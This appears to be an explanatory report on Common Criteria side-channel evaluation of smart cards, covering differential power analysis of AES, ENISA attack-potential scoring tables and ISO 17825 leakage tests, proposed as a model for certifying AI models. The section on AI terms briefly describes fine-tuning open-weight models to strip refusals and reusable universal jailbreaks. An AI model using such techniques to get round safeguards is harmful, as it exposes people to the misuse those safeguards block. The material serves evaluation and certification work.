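# Common Criteria side-channel evaluation as a model for certifying AI systems

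## Side-channel attacks and Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products, including the chips in bank cards, passports and security keys. A developer who wants a certificate submits the product to an independent laboratory, which examines it, attacks it and reports to a certification body. That body, often a government agency, decides whether to issue the certificate. Many of the attacks on chips are side-channel attacks, which recover a secret from physical effects of a computation, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. Evaluators score each successful attack by the effort it needs, and the chip fails if any attack takes less effort than the certificate requires.

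A comparable regime might work for certifying deployed AI models. Laboratories would attack a model much as they now attack a chip and measure the effort required, giving a certification body a definite result to certify. They could draw on decades of chip evaluation, including its failures. But a chip protects a fixed secret key that an attacker either recovers or does not, whereas people judge a model by its behaviour over a range of requests that nobody can list in full. Evaluators in the two fields also make different assumptions about what an attacker knows at the outset, and those assumptions determine how much assurance a passed test provides.

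### How power use reveals a key

A smart card may encrypt data with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 16-byte key. Nobody can try all 2^128 possible keys, but the card's power use depends on which transistors switch, and that depends on the data being processed. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) works through an attack on a real card that uses this dependence to recover the key.

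They put a resistor in series with the card's ground line and recorded the voltage with an oscilloscope while the card encrypted. Such a recording, a sequence of measurements taken during one operation, is called a trace. They collected 4,000 traces, using the same key and a different known input each time.

The weak point comes early in the encryption. The card combines each input byte X with the matching key byte K by exclusive-or (written ⊕, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit) and looks up the result in a fixed public table S. For a moment the card therefore handles the value

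I = S[X ⊕ K]

The attacker knows X and S but not K. A single byte of K has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can guess each one. For each guess, they compute I for all 4,000 traces and sort the traces into two piles, according to whether the last bit of I is 1 or 0. Then they average each pile and subtract one average from the other. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the difference stays near zero. With the right guess, the difference shows a spike at the moment when the card handles that bit. On this card the first key byte was 103, and the spikes for that guess stood out clearly from those for neighbouring values.

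The effect is small. On a scale from 0 to 255, the power reading averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each group. A single trace is therefore very weak evidence of the bit's value. With about 2,000 traces in each group, however, the sampling error of the difference shrinks to about 0.3 units, so a gap of 5 units is unmistakable. The attacker then reuses the same traces for the other 15 bytes. Recovering the whole key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests.

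Real attacks often fail to recover the full key. The traces may leave several plausible candidates for each byte, and the attacker then tries combinations in order of likelihood. Key rank is the number of candidate keys the attacker must try before reaching the right one. At a rank of 2^32, about four billion, an ordinary computer can finish the search. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide for evaluators from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats partial results as dangerous because brute force may recover the rest of the key.

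Masking is a common defence. The card splits a sensitive value v into random shares, for example v ⊕ r and r, using a fresh random number r for every encryption, and computes on the shares separately. Power use at any single moment then depends on a number that looks random, so the sorting described above reveals nothing. An attacker can respond with a higher-order attack, which combines measurements from two or more moments of the same encryption, or of power and radiation at the same moment. This usually takes many more traces.

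Attackers also benefit from practising beforehand. In a non-profiled attack, they assume from experience how power use relates to data, for instance that it grows with the number of 1s in a value. In a profiled attack, they first obtain a copy of the device with a secret they know or can choose, measure it, and build a statistical model of its leakage before attacking the real target. According to ENISA, profiled attacks that use machine learning can defeat implementations that withstand non-profiled attacks, even higher-order ones.

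The number of measurements an attack needs means little unless one also knows what the testers had to work with. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, describes an example. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had released a masked AES program, and preliminary checks with up to 100,000 measurements found no sign that its power use depended on the data. Two researchers then attacked it using the source code, and they knew the key and the random numbers while they built their model. They reduced the key rank below 2^32 with fewer than 2,000 measurements. Azouaoui and colleagues write that the attack becomes substantially harder without the source code or the random numbers.

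### The standard and its documents

Common Criteria dates from 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged their separate security criteria, partly to spare developers a new evaluation in every country. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that by March 2021 the arrangement for recognising certificates had 31 member nations, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

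The Common Criteria standard is ISO/IEC 15408. Its companion methodology, ISO/IEC 18045 (ISO, 2026), sets out the minimum actions an evaluator performs. ISO published new editions of both in May 2026. The changes listed for the first part of the standard are mainly revised terminology, closer alignment with the methodology and corrected mistakes (ISO, 2026).

Every evaluation starts by defining the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact product version and configuration that the laboratory examines. The TOE may be a whole product, part of one or several products together. Everything outside it belongs to the operational environment.

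The developer then writes a security target, which names the assets to protect, the threats against them and the assumptions about how people will use the product. It also divides responsibility for countering those threats between the product and its environment. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard*, an ANSSI tutorial (Lomne, 2016), uses the biometric passport as an example. The passport must keep its data confidential and resist information leakage and cloning. The issuing state must ensure that passports receive the right personal data and that border terminals follow the rules. Evaluators check whether the passport meets its requirements and assume that the state meets its own.

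A developer can start from a protection profile instead of writing all this from scratch. A protection profile is a template of security requirements for a category of product, such as passports, and often comes from a community of users. Buyers can compare products more easily when they follow the same profile.

The best-known figure on a certificate is the evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). A higher EAL means that evaluators checked the developer's claims more rigorously, not that the developer claimed more, so a product with modest security features can reach a high level.

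AVA_VAN, the level of vulnerability analysis, indicates how capable an attacker the product must resist. Most of the other requirements concern whether the product matches its documents. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require resistance to attackers with basic attack potential, AVA_VAN.3 to enhanced-basic, AVA_VAN.4 to moderate and AVA_VAN.5 to high. Common Criteria (2022) defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability", and for smart cards evaluators score it by adding up points for time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation includes only AVA_VAN.3, but chip makers often choose a higher level for this one requirement, which is indicated by a label such as "EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5".

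### From claim to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a passport office a passport chip with an AVA_VAN.5 certificate. The office could in principle test the chip itself. According to Common Criteria, evaluations exist because many owners of valuable assets lack the expertise or resources to do such testing and do not want to rely solely on the developer's claims.

The company writes its security target and hires an evaluation laboratory, known in Europe as an ITSEF (IT security evaluation facility). The laboratory must be accredited for this kind of work. The company pays the laboratory, an arrangement that economists have criticised. Lomne notes that in France the certification body charges nothing, because the state regards certification as a public service.

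The laboratory receives design documents, source code and samples of the chip. Its evaluators check that the security target is coherent and that the documents describe the chip they received. They set up the chip following the developer's instructions, since a buyer will have no other guidance, and test whether its security functions work. Then they use what they have learned about the design to list possible attacks and try them.

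ENISA expects attack testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. It allows one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip, such as a complete passport, because a composite evaluation reuses the earlier results. Testing is short compared with the years a passport stays in use, so evaluators may extrapolate from a partial attack. If they recover part of a key and can show how the rest would follow, they don't have to finish the attack, but they must justify the score they give it. The developer can contest the score, and the certification body decides if the two sides cannot agree.

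Finally, the laboratory writes an evaluation technical report with its verdict and the evidence for it. The certification body reviews the report and, if it has no objection, issues the certificate and a public certification report. The technical report stays confidential. An evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), in which a former evaluator at an American laboratory studies failed and troubled evaluations.

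### What a certificate covers

A certificate means only that an accredited laboratory evaluated one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the common methodology, and that a certification body reviewed the work. Patel stresses that it does not cover the next software version, a product whose operator has changed the settings, or any feature outside the boundary of the TOE, even the feature customers use most. A developer can also move a security function into the operational environment, where it becomes an assumption that nobody tests. One such move may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

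The certification body also does not state that the product has no vulnerabilities. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test attacks that require more than the claimed attack potential, and they classify weaknesses that only such attacks could exploit as residual vulnerabilities. A product can therefore hold an AVA_VAN.3 certificate even if its evaluators know of an attack that a better-equipped adversary could carry out. The standard also does not cover the inherent strength of a cipher, which each national scheme has to address separately.

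ISO warns in the standard that unsuitable methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can lead to "meaningless evaluation results", and advises buyers to consider which properties the evaluators examined and how. A certificate can be wrong even within its scope, and researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in products certified at high levels.

### The European scheme

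For many years European agencies recognised one another's chip certificates under an agreement called SOG-IS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) gave Common Criteria certification a basis in EU law and created a single scheme, EUCC. Under EUCC, developers may not assess their own products. Certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period, and any product sold under one must be identical to the product the laboratory evaluated.

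EUCC defines two assurance levels. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5. The name "high" can mislead, because a product at that level may have shown resistance only to attackers with enhanced-basic potential. The official label also includes the AVA_VAN number, which is more informative than the name of the level.

The regulation also limits which products can be certified at the two highest levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. A product must belong to one of two technical domains (smart cards and similar devices, or hardware devices with security boxes) or to a category with a suitable protection profile on an official list. Any other product needs an exception, for which a national authority must approve the evaluation method. AI models belong to neither domain. The restriction makes sense because a claim to resist a highly capable attacker is meaningful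 only where specialists have already agreed on which attacks to try and how to score them.

In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* amended the scheme. ENISA must now publish the security target for every certificate, so buyers can see what the developer claimed. The amendment also distinguishes minor changes to a certified product from major ones, which require a new evaluation. It brings the current version of ENISA's guide to scoring attacks into force.

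### Terms for AI models

The AI models most relevant to the comparison are language models, which take in text and produce text. Training sets a model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an interface, where the customer sends text and gets text back. The developer can then monitor requests, close an account or replace the model without the customer's involvement. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone can run a private copy, study its internals and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. One way to alter a model is to fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Companies fine-tune models to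 suit a particular task, but an attacker can use the same technique to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

That tendency is one example of a safeguard, a measure to prevent harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some also run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak can be reused to make a model comply with most requests it should refuse. The person who finds one can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

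## How the attacker's budget is scored

A chip can pass at AVA_VAN.5 even if evaluators break it, provided that every successful attack was hard enough to score at least 31 points (Lomne). Evaluators take the points from a table in ENISA's guide to attack potential, which a European working group of certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers maintains.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

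Evaluators score each attack in two phases. Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing for the first time that it works on the product, including any work on the test equipment. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different person repeats it, using a step-by-step script from the first attacker. For example, if the attack uses a laser to disturb a computation, the script includes where on the chip to aim and when to fire, so the second attacker doesn't have to search for the right spot.

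The general Common Criteria methodology does not score the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Smart card specialists added this distinction because organisations that rely on certificates need to know both. A bank might accept an attack that takes a team of specialists several months for each card. It would worry much more about an attack that takes several months to develop but only an afternoon per card once someone posts the script online. A universal jailbreak for an AI model similarly becomes easy to repeat once someone publishes it.

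The assumption that attackers share everything is a worst case. ENISA acknowledges that it may not hold for criminals who attack for profit, since sharing would give their method to rivals.

Evaluators then add the two scores, because a complete attack needs both phases. This loses some information, since an attack with 20 points for identification and 11 for exploitation gets the same total as one with 15 and 16, although the first is easier to repeat. Both scores appear only in the laboratory's confidential technical report, and the certificate shows just the AVA_VAN level.

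### The points

These are the points in the current version of the table:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
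| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
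| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Public to critical | 0 to 9 | Does not apply |

The table comes from version 2 of the guide, dated February 2025. Under an amendment that the European Commission made in December 2025, certifications begun since 29 December must use version 2, while those already under way could keep the earlier version. The amendment makes out of date a notice in version 2 that still describes it as a draft without legal force. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the agency's web page for the guide, lists version 2 as the applicable text and version 1.2 as archived.

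**Elapsed time** counts for more in exploitation than in identification. An attack that takes just under a month scores 3 points in identification, when it is first carried out, and 6 in exploitation, when it is repeated. The weighting makes sense because an attacker must spend the exploitation time again on every device.

Sometimes evaluators have to invent a technique that will also work on other products. The time and expertise needed to invent it earn points only up to a date that the certification body sets and then agrees with its counterparts. After that date, evaluators treat the technique as something attackers already have. The same attack on the same chip can therefore score fewer points a few years later.

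**Expertise.** A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise a new attack, implement one from a recently published paper, or adapt a known attack to an unfamiliar countermeasure. ENISA also classifies people who can operate very complex machines as experts, even when the attack is well known. One such machine is the focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits inside a chip.

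"Multiple experts" means experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation, so two side-channel specialists don't qualify. Lomne's example is an attack that combines malicious software on the card with a laser.

Laboratories must also disregard their own advantages. A laboratory that has tested similar chips may already have a suitable procedure, but its evaluators must rate the attack by what an outsider would need to carry it out.

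The **knowledge of the product** factor depends on how closely the developer guards the information an attacker needs. The developer shares restricted information, such as a non-public datasheet, with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays with particular teams at the developer, and critical information stays with teams that have a strict need to know. Lomne gives design descriptions as an example of sensitive information and source code as an example of critical information. Only a few individuals have access to critical+ information, such as the source code of the hardware itself.

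The laboratory may get much of this material from the developer, but that doesn't lower the rating, because the points represent the difficulty for an outsider. The factor usually scores zero in exploitation, since the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs to know.

**Access to samples.** The general methodology rates the attacker's "window of opportunity". For smart cards, ENISA replaces this with the number of samples the attack needs, because an attacker can buy a card and work on it at home for as long as necessary. An attack may need many samples because it destroys some, works only some of the time or combines data from several. If the developer claims the chip's packaging as part of the product, packaging that is hard to remove can add up to 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation.

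**Equipment.** The main guide to the level is the purchase price of each tool:

- up to 10,000 euros: standard, such as a PC, a simple oscilloscope or a high-end graphics card
- 10,000 to 200,000 euros: specialised, such as a high-end oscilloscope, a laser workstation or a station for measuring electromagnetic signals
- over 200,000 euros: bespoke, such as a high-end focused ion beam or a workstation for reverse engineering chips

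The equipment rating depends on more than price. Evaluators may rate an expensive machine lower if attackers can rent it, and software that nobody sells can count as bespoke. An attack that needs two clearly different specialised test benches also counts as bespoke. Benches for side-channel and fault attacks are usually too similar for that, so using both adds only one point.

When an attack needs several kinds of expertise, knowledge or equipment, evaluators normally count only the highest level within each factor.

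**Open samples.** The sixth factor covers special copies of the device that let evaluators run test software or work with a secret they already know. It adds points only in the identification phase, under separate rules.

### Master keys shared by all devices

Some products contain a secret master key that is the same in every device. If an attacker extracts it during identification, the script for the second attacker can include the key. There is then nothing left to extract from the next device, so ENISA's general rule is to award no points for exploitation.

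Identification alone must then reach 31 points. Without open samples or extra points for packaging, the highest scores in the table add up to only 32 (6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7). An attack could reach 31 only if it took more than a month and required experts in several fields, the most closely guarded design information, several kinds of bespoke equipment and at least 30 samples. A design with a separate key in each device has a large advantage, since an attacker has to repeat at least part of the work for each device.

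### Attacks that are not practical

Evaluators can also rate a factor "not practical", meaning that the attack would be useless to an attacker. One such rating gives the whole attack a rating of high, whatever the scores for the other factors.

The limit on elapsed time depends on how long the secret stays valuable. ENISA describes a card that holds only its own keys, in a system that deactivates those keys within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is not practical against that card. If the card holds keys for the whole system, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile. ENISA prefers a decision for each specific attack, but where evaluators need a general limit, it suggests three to five years, after which issuers normally replace a generation of cards.

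For samples, the limit depends on n, the number of devices the manufacturer expects to build. "Not practical" starts at the lower of two numbers in each phase, rounded down to a whole device:

- identification: 2,000 or n / (1 + (log n)²)
- exploitation: 500 or n / (1 + (log n)³)

ENISA gives the example of 20,000 devices. The base-10 logarithm of 20,000 is about 4.30. The identification limit is 20,000 divided by one plus the square of that logarithm, which is 20,000 / 19.5, or 1,025 samples. The exploitation limit uses the cube instead of the square, which gives 20,000 / 80.6, or 248 samples.

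The formulas matter mostly for small production runs. With 1,000 devices, the limits fall to 100 and 35, presumably because an attacker would struggle to obtain a large share of so few. Above about 53,000 devices, the limits are fixed at 2,000 and 500, even for a bank card or passport chip made in the millions.

### Adding up the score

The total determines which attackers the product can claim to resist:

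| Attack potential resisted | Total points |
|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| High | 31 and above |

A high score is good news for the developer, since it means the attack was difficult. The lowest-scoring successful attack decides the result.

Suppose an expert spends more than a month developing attack A, a side-channel attack on a new chip, using a restricted datasheet, a few samples and specialised equipment. A proficient attacker can then repeat it in less than a week with the same class of equipment. Attack B takes just as long to develop and to repeat, but it needs multiple experts for development and bespoke equipment for both phases.

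| Factor | A: identification | A: exploitation | B: identification | B: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum | 15 | 10 | 19 | 12 |

Attack A totals 25 points, so the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 but would pass AVA_VAN.4. Attack B totals 31, the minimum for AVA_VAN.5, so a chip whose lowest-scoring successful attack is B passes.

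Lomne's tutorial contains fictional but realistic examples that show how much common defences add to an attack's score. In one, an evaluator attacks an AES circuit with no countermeasures. Identification takes 10,000 measurements and about three hours, and exploitation takes 1,000 measurements and about twenty minutes. The attack scores 15 points, most of them for needing an expert in the identification phase and a side-channel measurement bench in both phases.

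A second AES circuit has masking and an irregular clock, which makes traces hard to align. Identification takes a million measurements and about eleven days of work, plus time to understand the masking. Exploitation takes half a million measurements and less than a week. The total is 27. The two defences add 12 points, but the chip still fails AVA_VAN.5. The total includes 4 points for an open sample under the 2016 table. An open sample would get 5 points today, and the chip would still fail.

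The highest score in the tutorial, 38, goes to an attack that uses a focused ion beam to get past a protective shield and read instructions from inside the chip. Each phase takes less than a month. Nine of those points are for access to the hardware's source code, which the attacker needs to find the right place to cut. If that code leaked to the public, the score would fall to 29 and the chip would no longer meet the AVA_VAN.5 threshold. A high rating can therefore depend partly on the developer keeping documents secret, which is one reason evaluators audit development sites as well as chips.

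### From three months of testing to a rating

ENISA expects an evaluator to spend at most about three months on attacks, so the time in the score is an estimate of how long the complete attack would take, not the hours the laboratory spent. Evaluators often also estimate the exploitation phase rather than carry it out in full.

Evaluators can award the points for more than four months only if they have found an attack path and have measurements or analysis that show how the attack time grows. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. They might, for example, break a cipher with its countermeasure at several weak settings, record how many traces each attack needs, and extrapolate to the setting in the real product.

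Developers benefit from higher scores, and many of the entries are debatable. If the developer disputes a well-supported extrapolation, the laboratory must do extra testing and inform the certification body, which makes the final decision. The extra testing is added to the planned evaluation, so a dispute can't take time away from other attacks.

### Do the points measure cost?

The levels within each factor are ordinal, so the table ranks an expert above a proficient attacker but doesn't establish how much more skilled the expert is. Adding the points treats a point in one factor as equal to a point in another. In identification, an expert who needs less than an hour scores 0 for time and 5 for expertise, while a proficient attacker who needs just under a month scores 3 for time and 2 for expertise. Both total 5, although a month's work would normally cost far more than an hour of an expert's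 time.

One defence of the scoring is that points represent scarcity as well as money. Few people can invent a new attack, and a criminal group may be unable to hire one of them at any price. The points for time also rise roughly with its logarithm, increasing slowly as the intervals grow from an hour to a day, a week and a month. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities themselves, which suits labour, because its cost is time multiplied by a rate of pay, but doesn't suit equipment. A 300,000-euro microscope costs the same whether the attacker uses it for a day or a month, so its price should be added to the cost of labour, not multiplied by it.

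Adding up the points can apparently give the wrong rating. ENISA's guide says that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least moderate. But an expert might need such equipment and still complete each phase in under a day, with public knowledge and few samples. That attack would score 11 points for identification and 13 for exploitation, and the total of 24 is only enhanced-basic. Evaluators would have to reconsider the entries or override the total.

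Small differences can also change the verdict. If the expert in attack A had finished a few days sooner, in just under a month, identification would earn 2 points fewer. The total would drop to 23, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.4 as well. If the laboratory decided that attackers can easily rent the bespoke machine in attack B and reclassified it as specialised, each phase would lose 2 points and the total would fall from 31 to 27. The bands make no distinction above 31, so a chip that barely passes gets the same rating as one with a large margin.

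*CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017) shows how much judgement can vary. Slegers, a consultant who had worked in evaluation, rated an attack whose identification takes more than six months, giving a range for most factors. The total ran from 24 points, at which the chip would fail even AVA_VAN.4, to infinity, at which it would pass AVA_VAN.5. A later slide lists anything beyond three months as not practical, which makes the total infinite regardless of the other factors. Under ENISA's suggested limit of three to five years, the same attack would normally receive a finite score.

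Car makers have had similar trouble with a related table. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examined the example scores in the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, which derive from the same general methodology as the smart card table. It rated four hardware attacks under different assumptions about who was attacking and whether the method was already published. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on the car's software, received all four possible ratings, from "very low" to "high" feasibility. Whether the method was published changed the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and who was attacking changed the points for window of opportunity by up to 10. Both shifts can exceed the width of the scale's two middle bands, which are 5 and 6 points wide.

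The smart card table reduces both problems. It scores the person who invents an attack and the person who repeats it separately, while the automotive standard gives a single score that depends heavily on which of them the analyst has in mind. It also counts samples instead of rating a window of opportunity, which analysts interpret in very different ways, according to Breier and Hou. At the one-month mark, its points for time spent on identification rise from 3 to 5, while the automotive table jumps from 4 to 17. But the smart card table still has cut-offs, and it is still unclear when a published technique stops earning points for its invention. Breier and Hou also cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving that concluded an attacker's effort can't be expressed as a single value.

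Other fields have adapted the method to suit their products. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) rates attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys using quantum states of light. It leaves out elapsed time, scores each attack in a single step and adjusts the severity scale to match, so its totals can't be compared with those for smart cards.

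The points are best understood as a shared convention for ranking attacks on similar products. An attack that scores 30 doesn't necessarily cost twice as much as one that scores 15, and the table gives no way to convert points into euros. Consistent scoring depends on specialists who have seen many attacks and agree on how to rate them. ENISA therefore refers evaluators to the certification bodies for examples of rated attacks, and expects the group behind the table to revise it as tools become cheaper and easier to obtain.

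## From black-box to white-box tests of cryptographic devices

Evaluators can score only the attacks they find, and those depend heavily on how much access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they send inputs to a device, read its outputs and measure its power use or radiation from outside. With white-box access, they also see a chip's source code, design and secrets. The equivalent for an AI model would be its weights and training details. The main North American standard for cryptographic devices relies on tests that are close to black-box. Common Criteria evaluators get much more access, and some researchers want evaluators to have full access from the start.

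### Leakage detection

FIPS 140-3 sets security requirements in the United States and Canada for cryptographic modules, the devices and components that hold keys and encrypt data. Unlike its predecessor, it covers side-channel attacks. Saarinen (2022), in *WiP*, expected the tests at levels 3 and 4, the two highest, to come from the international standard ISO/IEC 17825. According to Schaffer (2020), in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*, the programme that validates modules can replace the international list of approved tests with its own.

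For ciphers such as AES, ISO/IEC 17825 requires the laboratory only to look for statistical signs that the device's power use or radiation depends on the data it processes. This procedure is called leakage detection, and it does not require the laboratory to recover a key.

The usual method comes from a 2011 proposal by the company Cryptography Research. The tester records the device encrypting one fixed input many times, then encrypting random inputs with the same key. At each moment in the recordings, the tester uses a t-test to check whether the gap between the average measurements for the fixed and random inputs is too large, given the noise, to be chance. The tester also sorts the random-input recordings by particular intermediate values of the cipher and compares those groups. Then the tester repeats everything on a second set of recordings. The device fails if the same comparison finds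 a difference in the same direction at the same moment both times.

The 2016 edition of the standard fixed the number of traces at 10,000 for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. It did not make clear whether those numbers applied to each set of traces or to all of them together. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), has laboratories calculate the number of traces they need.

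Leakage detection is cheap and easy to repeat. ISO/IEC describes it as a "push-button" approach, and Saarinen points out that third parties can use such tests to check a device's countermeasures independently. The developer helps the laboratory by describing the algorithms and the design and letting it change the keys, and should also supply a signal that marks the start of each encryption. But the tests don't take into account how the developer wrote the code or which countermeasures it contains.

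### False alarms and missed leaks

A detection test can report a leak that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a leak of a given size. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald calculated the rates of both kinds of error for the standard's 2016 edition and found serious problems with each.

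The standard accepted a 5% risk of a false positive at each point compared, and a trace may contain thousands of points. Even when the test is repeated, a leak-free trace of only 600 points has a more than 50% chance of producing a matching pair of false positives. Laboratories that followed the standard exactly would fail almost every device, including secure ones. The 2011 proposal had avoided this by accepting a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 at each point.

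False negatives matter more to someone who relies on a certificate. For a single comparison, the number of traces needed is

N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d, the size of the leak, is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the tester will accept. If both error rates are 5%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.645, so N is about 52/d². On the smart card described earlier, the gap was 5 units and the standard deviation about 10, so d is about 0.5 and roughly 200 traces would be enough. A leak one-tenth that size needs a hundred times as many traces.

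To see which leak sizes matter in practice, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on two small processors and a custom radio-frequency chip. The smallest leaks that let them recover part of the key were about 0.04 in size. A single comparison needs about 32,000 traces to detect a leak of that size reliably, which is more than level 3 provided but fewer than level 4 did.

Those were easy targets. Other researchers have broken masked hardware using up to 500 million traces, which implies that attackers can exploit far smaller leaks. For a leak of size 0.001, the formula gives about 52 million traces. A single comparison with the 100,000 traces of level 4 would have a 3.6% chance of detecting such a leak, so a pass is almost no evidence that the leak is absent.

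A device that leaks in many places gives the tester more chances to detect a leak. If a trace of 1,400 points contains 30 leaks of size 0.04, the level 3 test finds at least one 93% of the time, even with the repetition. Well-protected software may leak at only one point in 100,000. Finding a leak of size 0.001 there, while limiting false alarms, would take about 180 million traces.

The standard's tests have limited coverage, and collecting more traces would not fix this. The t-test compares averages at each point in time separately, so it can miss leaks in a masked device that a higher-order attack would exploit by combining several points. The 2024 edition still requires tests only for first-order attacks, which do not combine points in this way. The tests also rely on one key and a few inputs to represent all the others, although AES-128 has 2^256 combinations of key and input.

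Whitnall and Oswald warn that an attacker may need far fewer traces to exploit a leak than a tester needs to detect it. A detection test searches broadly for any dependence on the data, while an attacker can aim at one weakness with a tool made for it. A tester's failure to detect a leak with 100,000 traces therefore doesn't show that an attacker would need at least that many.

The 2024 edition of the ISO/IEC standard acknowledges many of these limits. It describes its assurance as low to medium and says a high level is "not reachable due to the closed-box approach". It also warns that attackers with more resources may break a device that has passed. A device can even pass because the laboratory could not finish the test, for instance if the device limits how often anyone can repeat an operation. In doubtful cases the standard calls for white-box analysis, because a t-test can flag leakage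 of harmless data, such as the cipher's public input. The laboratory needs the documentation to tell whether the leak involves a secret.

### Open samples in Common Criteria

Common Criteria evaluators try to carry out real attacks, using the device's design documents and source code. They choose their attacks partly from a catalogue that specialists keep up to date. ENISA's public guide outlines these attacks, but the detailed descriptions are confidential. Azouaoui and colleagues object that nobody has given scientific grounds for what the catalogue includes, and that the best attack on a given chip might combine methods not yet in it. ENISA also says that the catalogue is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

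Even with the source code, some attacks would take too long to test on the finished product. An evaluator who wants to disturb a chip with a laser has to find the right spot, moment, beam width and energy. The chip may disable itself when it detects an attack, so the search could also use up many chips.

An open sample makes the search much faster. If the sample is a bare chip, the evaluator can run any test software on it and may be able to switch off countermeasures in the firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip. The developer must not alter the hardware, since results from a different circuit might not apply to the product. The evaluator uses the sample to find weak spots and then completes the attack on the real product.

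In a composite evaluation, such as one of a passport built on a certified chip, the evaluator can load test applications that lack the usual countermeasures. The underlying chip's protections stay on because the purpose is to test the new product, not to re-evaluate the chip.

A sample with known secrets keeps its countermeasures, but the evaluator knows or can set a secret such as a key or PIN. The evaluator can then check whether a partly recovered key is correct, stop there and estimate the time needed to recover the rest. Knowing the secret also lets the evaluator build the leakage model for a profiled attack. The evaluator must not use knowledge of one secret to attack a different one.

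Before requesting these samples, a laboratory must describe a possible attack, explain why it needs them and estimate the score with and without them. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body then agree on how to use the samples.

### How open samples affect the score

A real attacker might steal a special sample or persuade an insider to supply one. The points for using it therefore depend on how tightly the developer controls it:

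| Level of control | Points | Open samples | Known secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | Anyone can get one without checks | Anyone can learn the secret |
| Restricted | 2 | Other organisations can get one under a non-disclosure agreement | People who have signed such an agreement can learn it |
| Sensitive | 5 | Limited in number; outsiders need a strict reason, a specific contract and a secure site | Only identified teams or devices have it, under strong access controls |
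| Critical | 9 | Never leave the developer; only a few teams may use them | Never leaves the developer; only a few people or devices have it |
| Not practical | None; the attack rates as high | Does not apply | Even the developer cannot learn it, for example because the chip generates it internally |

Evaluators award these points only in the identification phase, because the rules forbid special samples in the exploitation phase. Giving a sample to the evaluation laboratory does not change the sample's level of control. If evaluators reuse what they learned from an open sample in an earlier evaluation, the points for that sample apply again.

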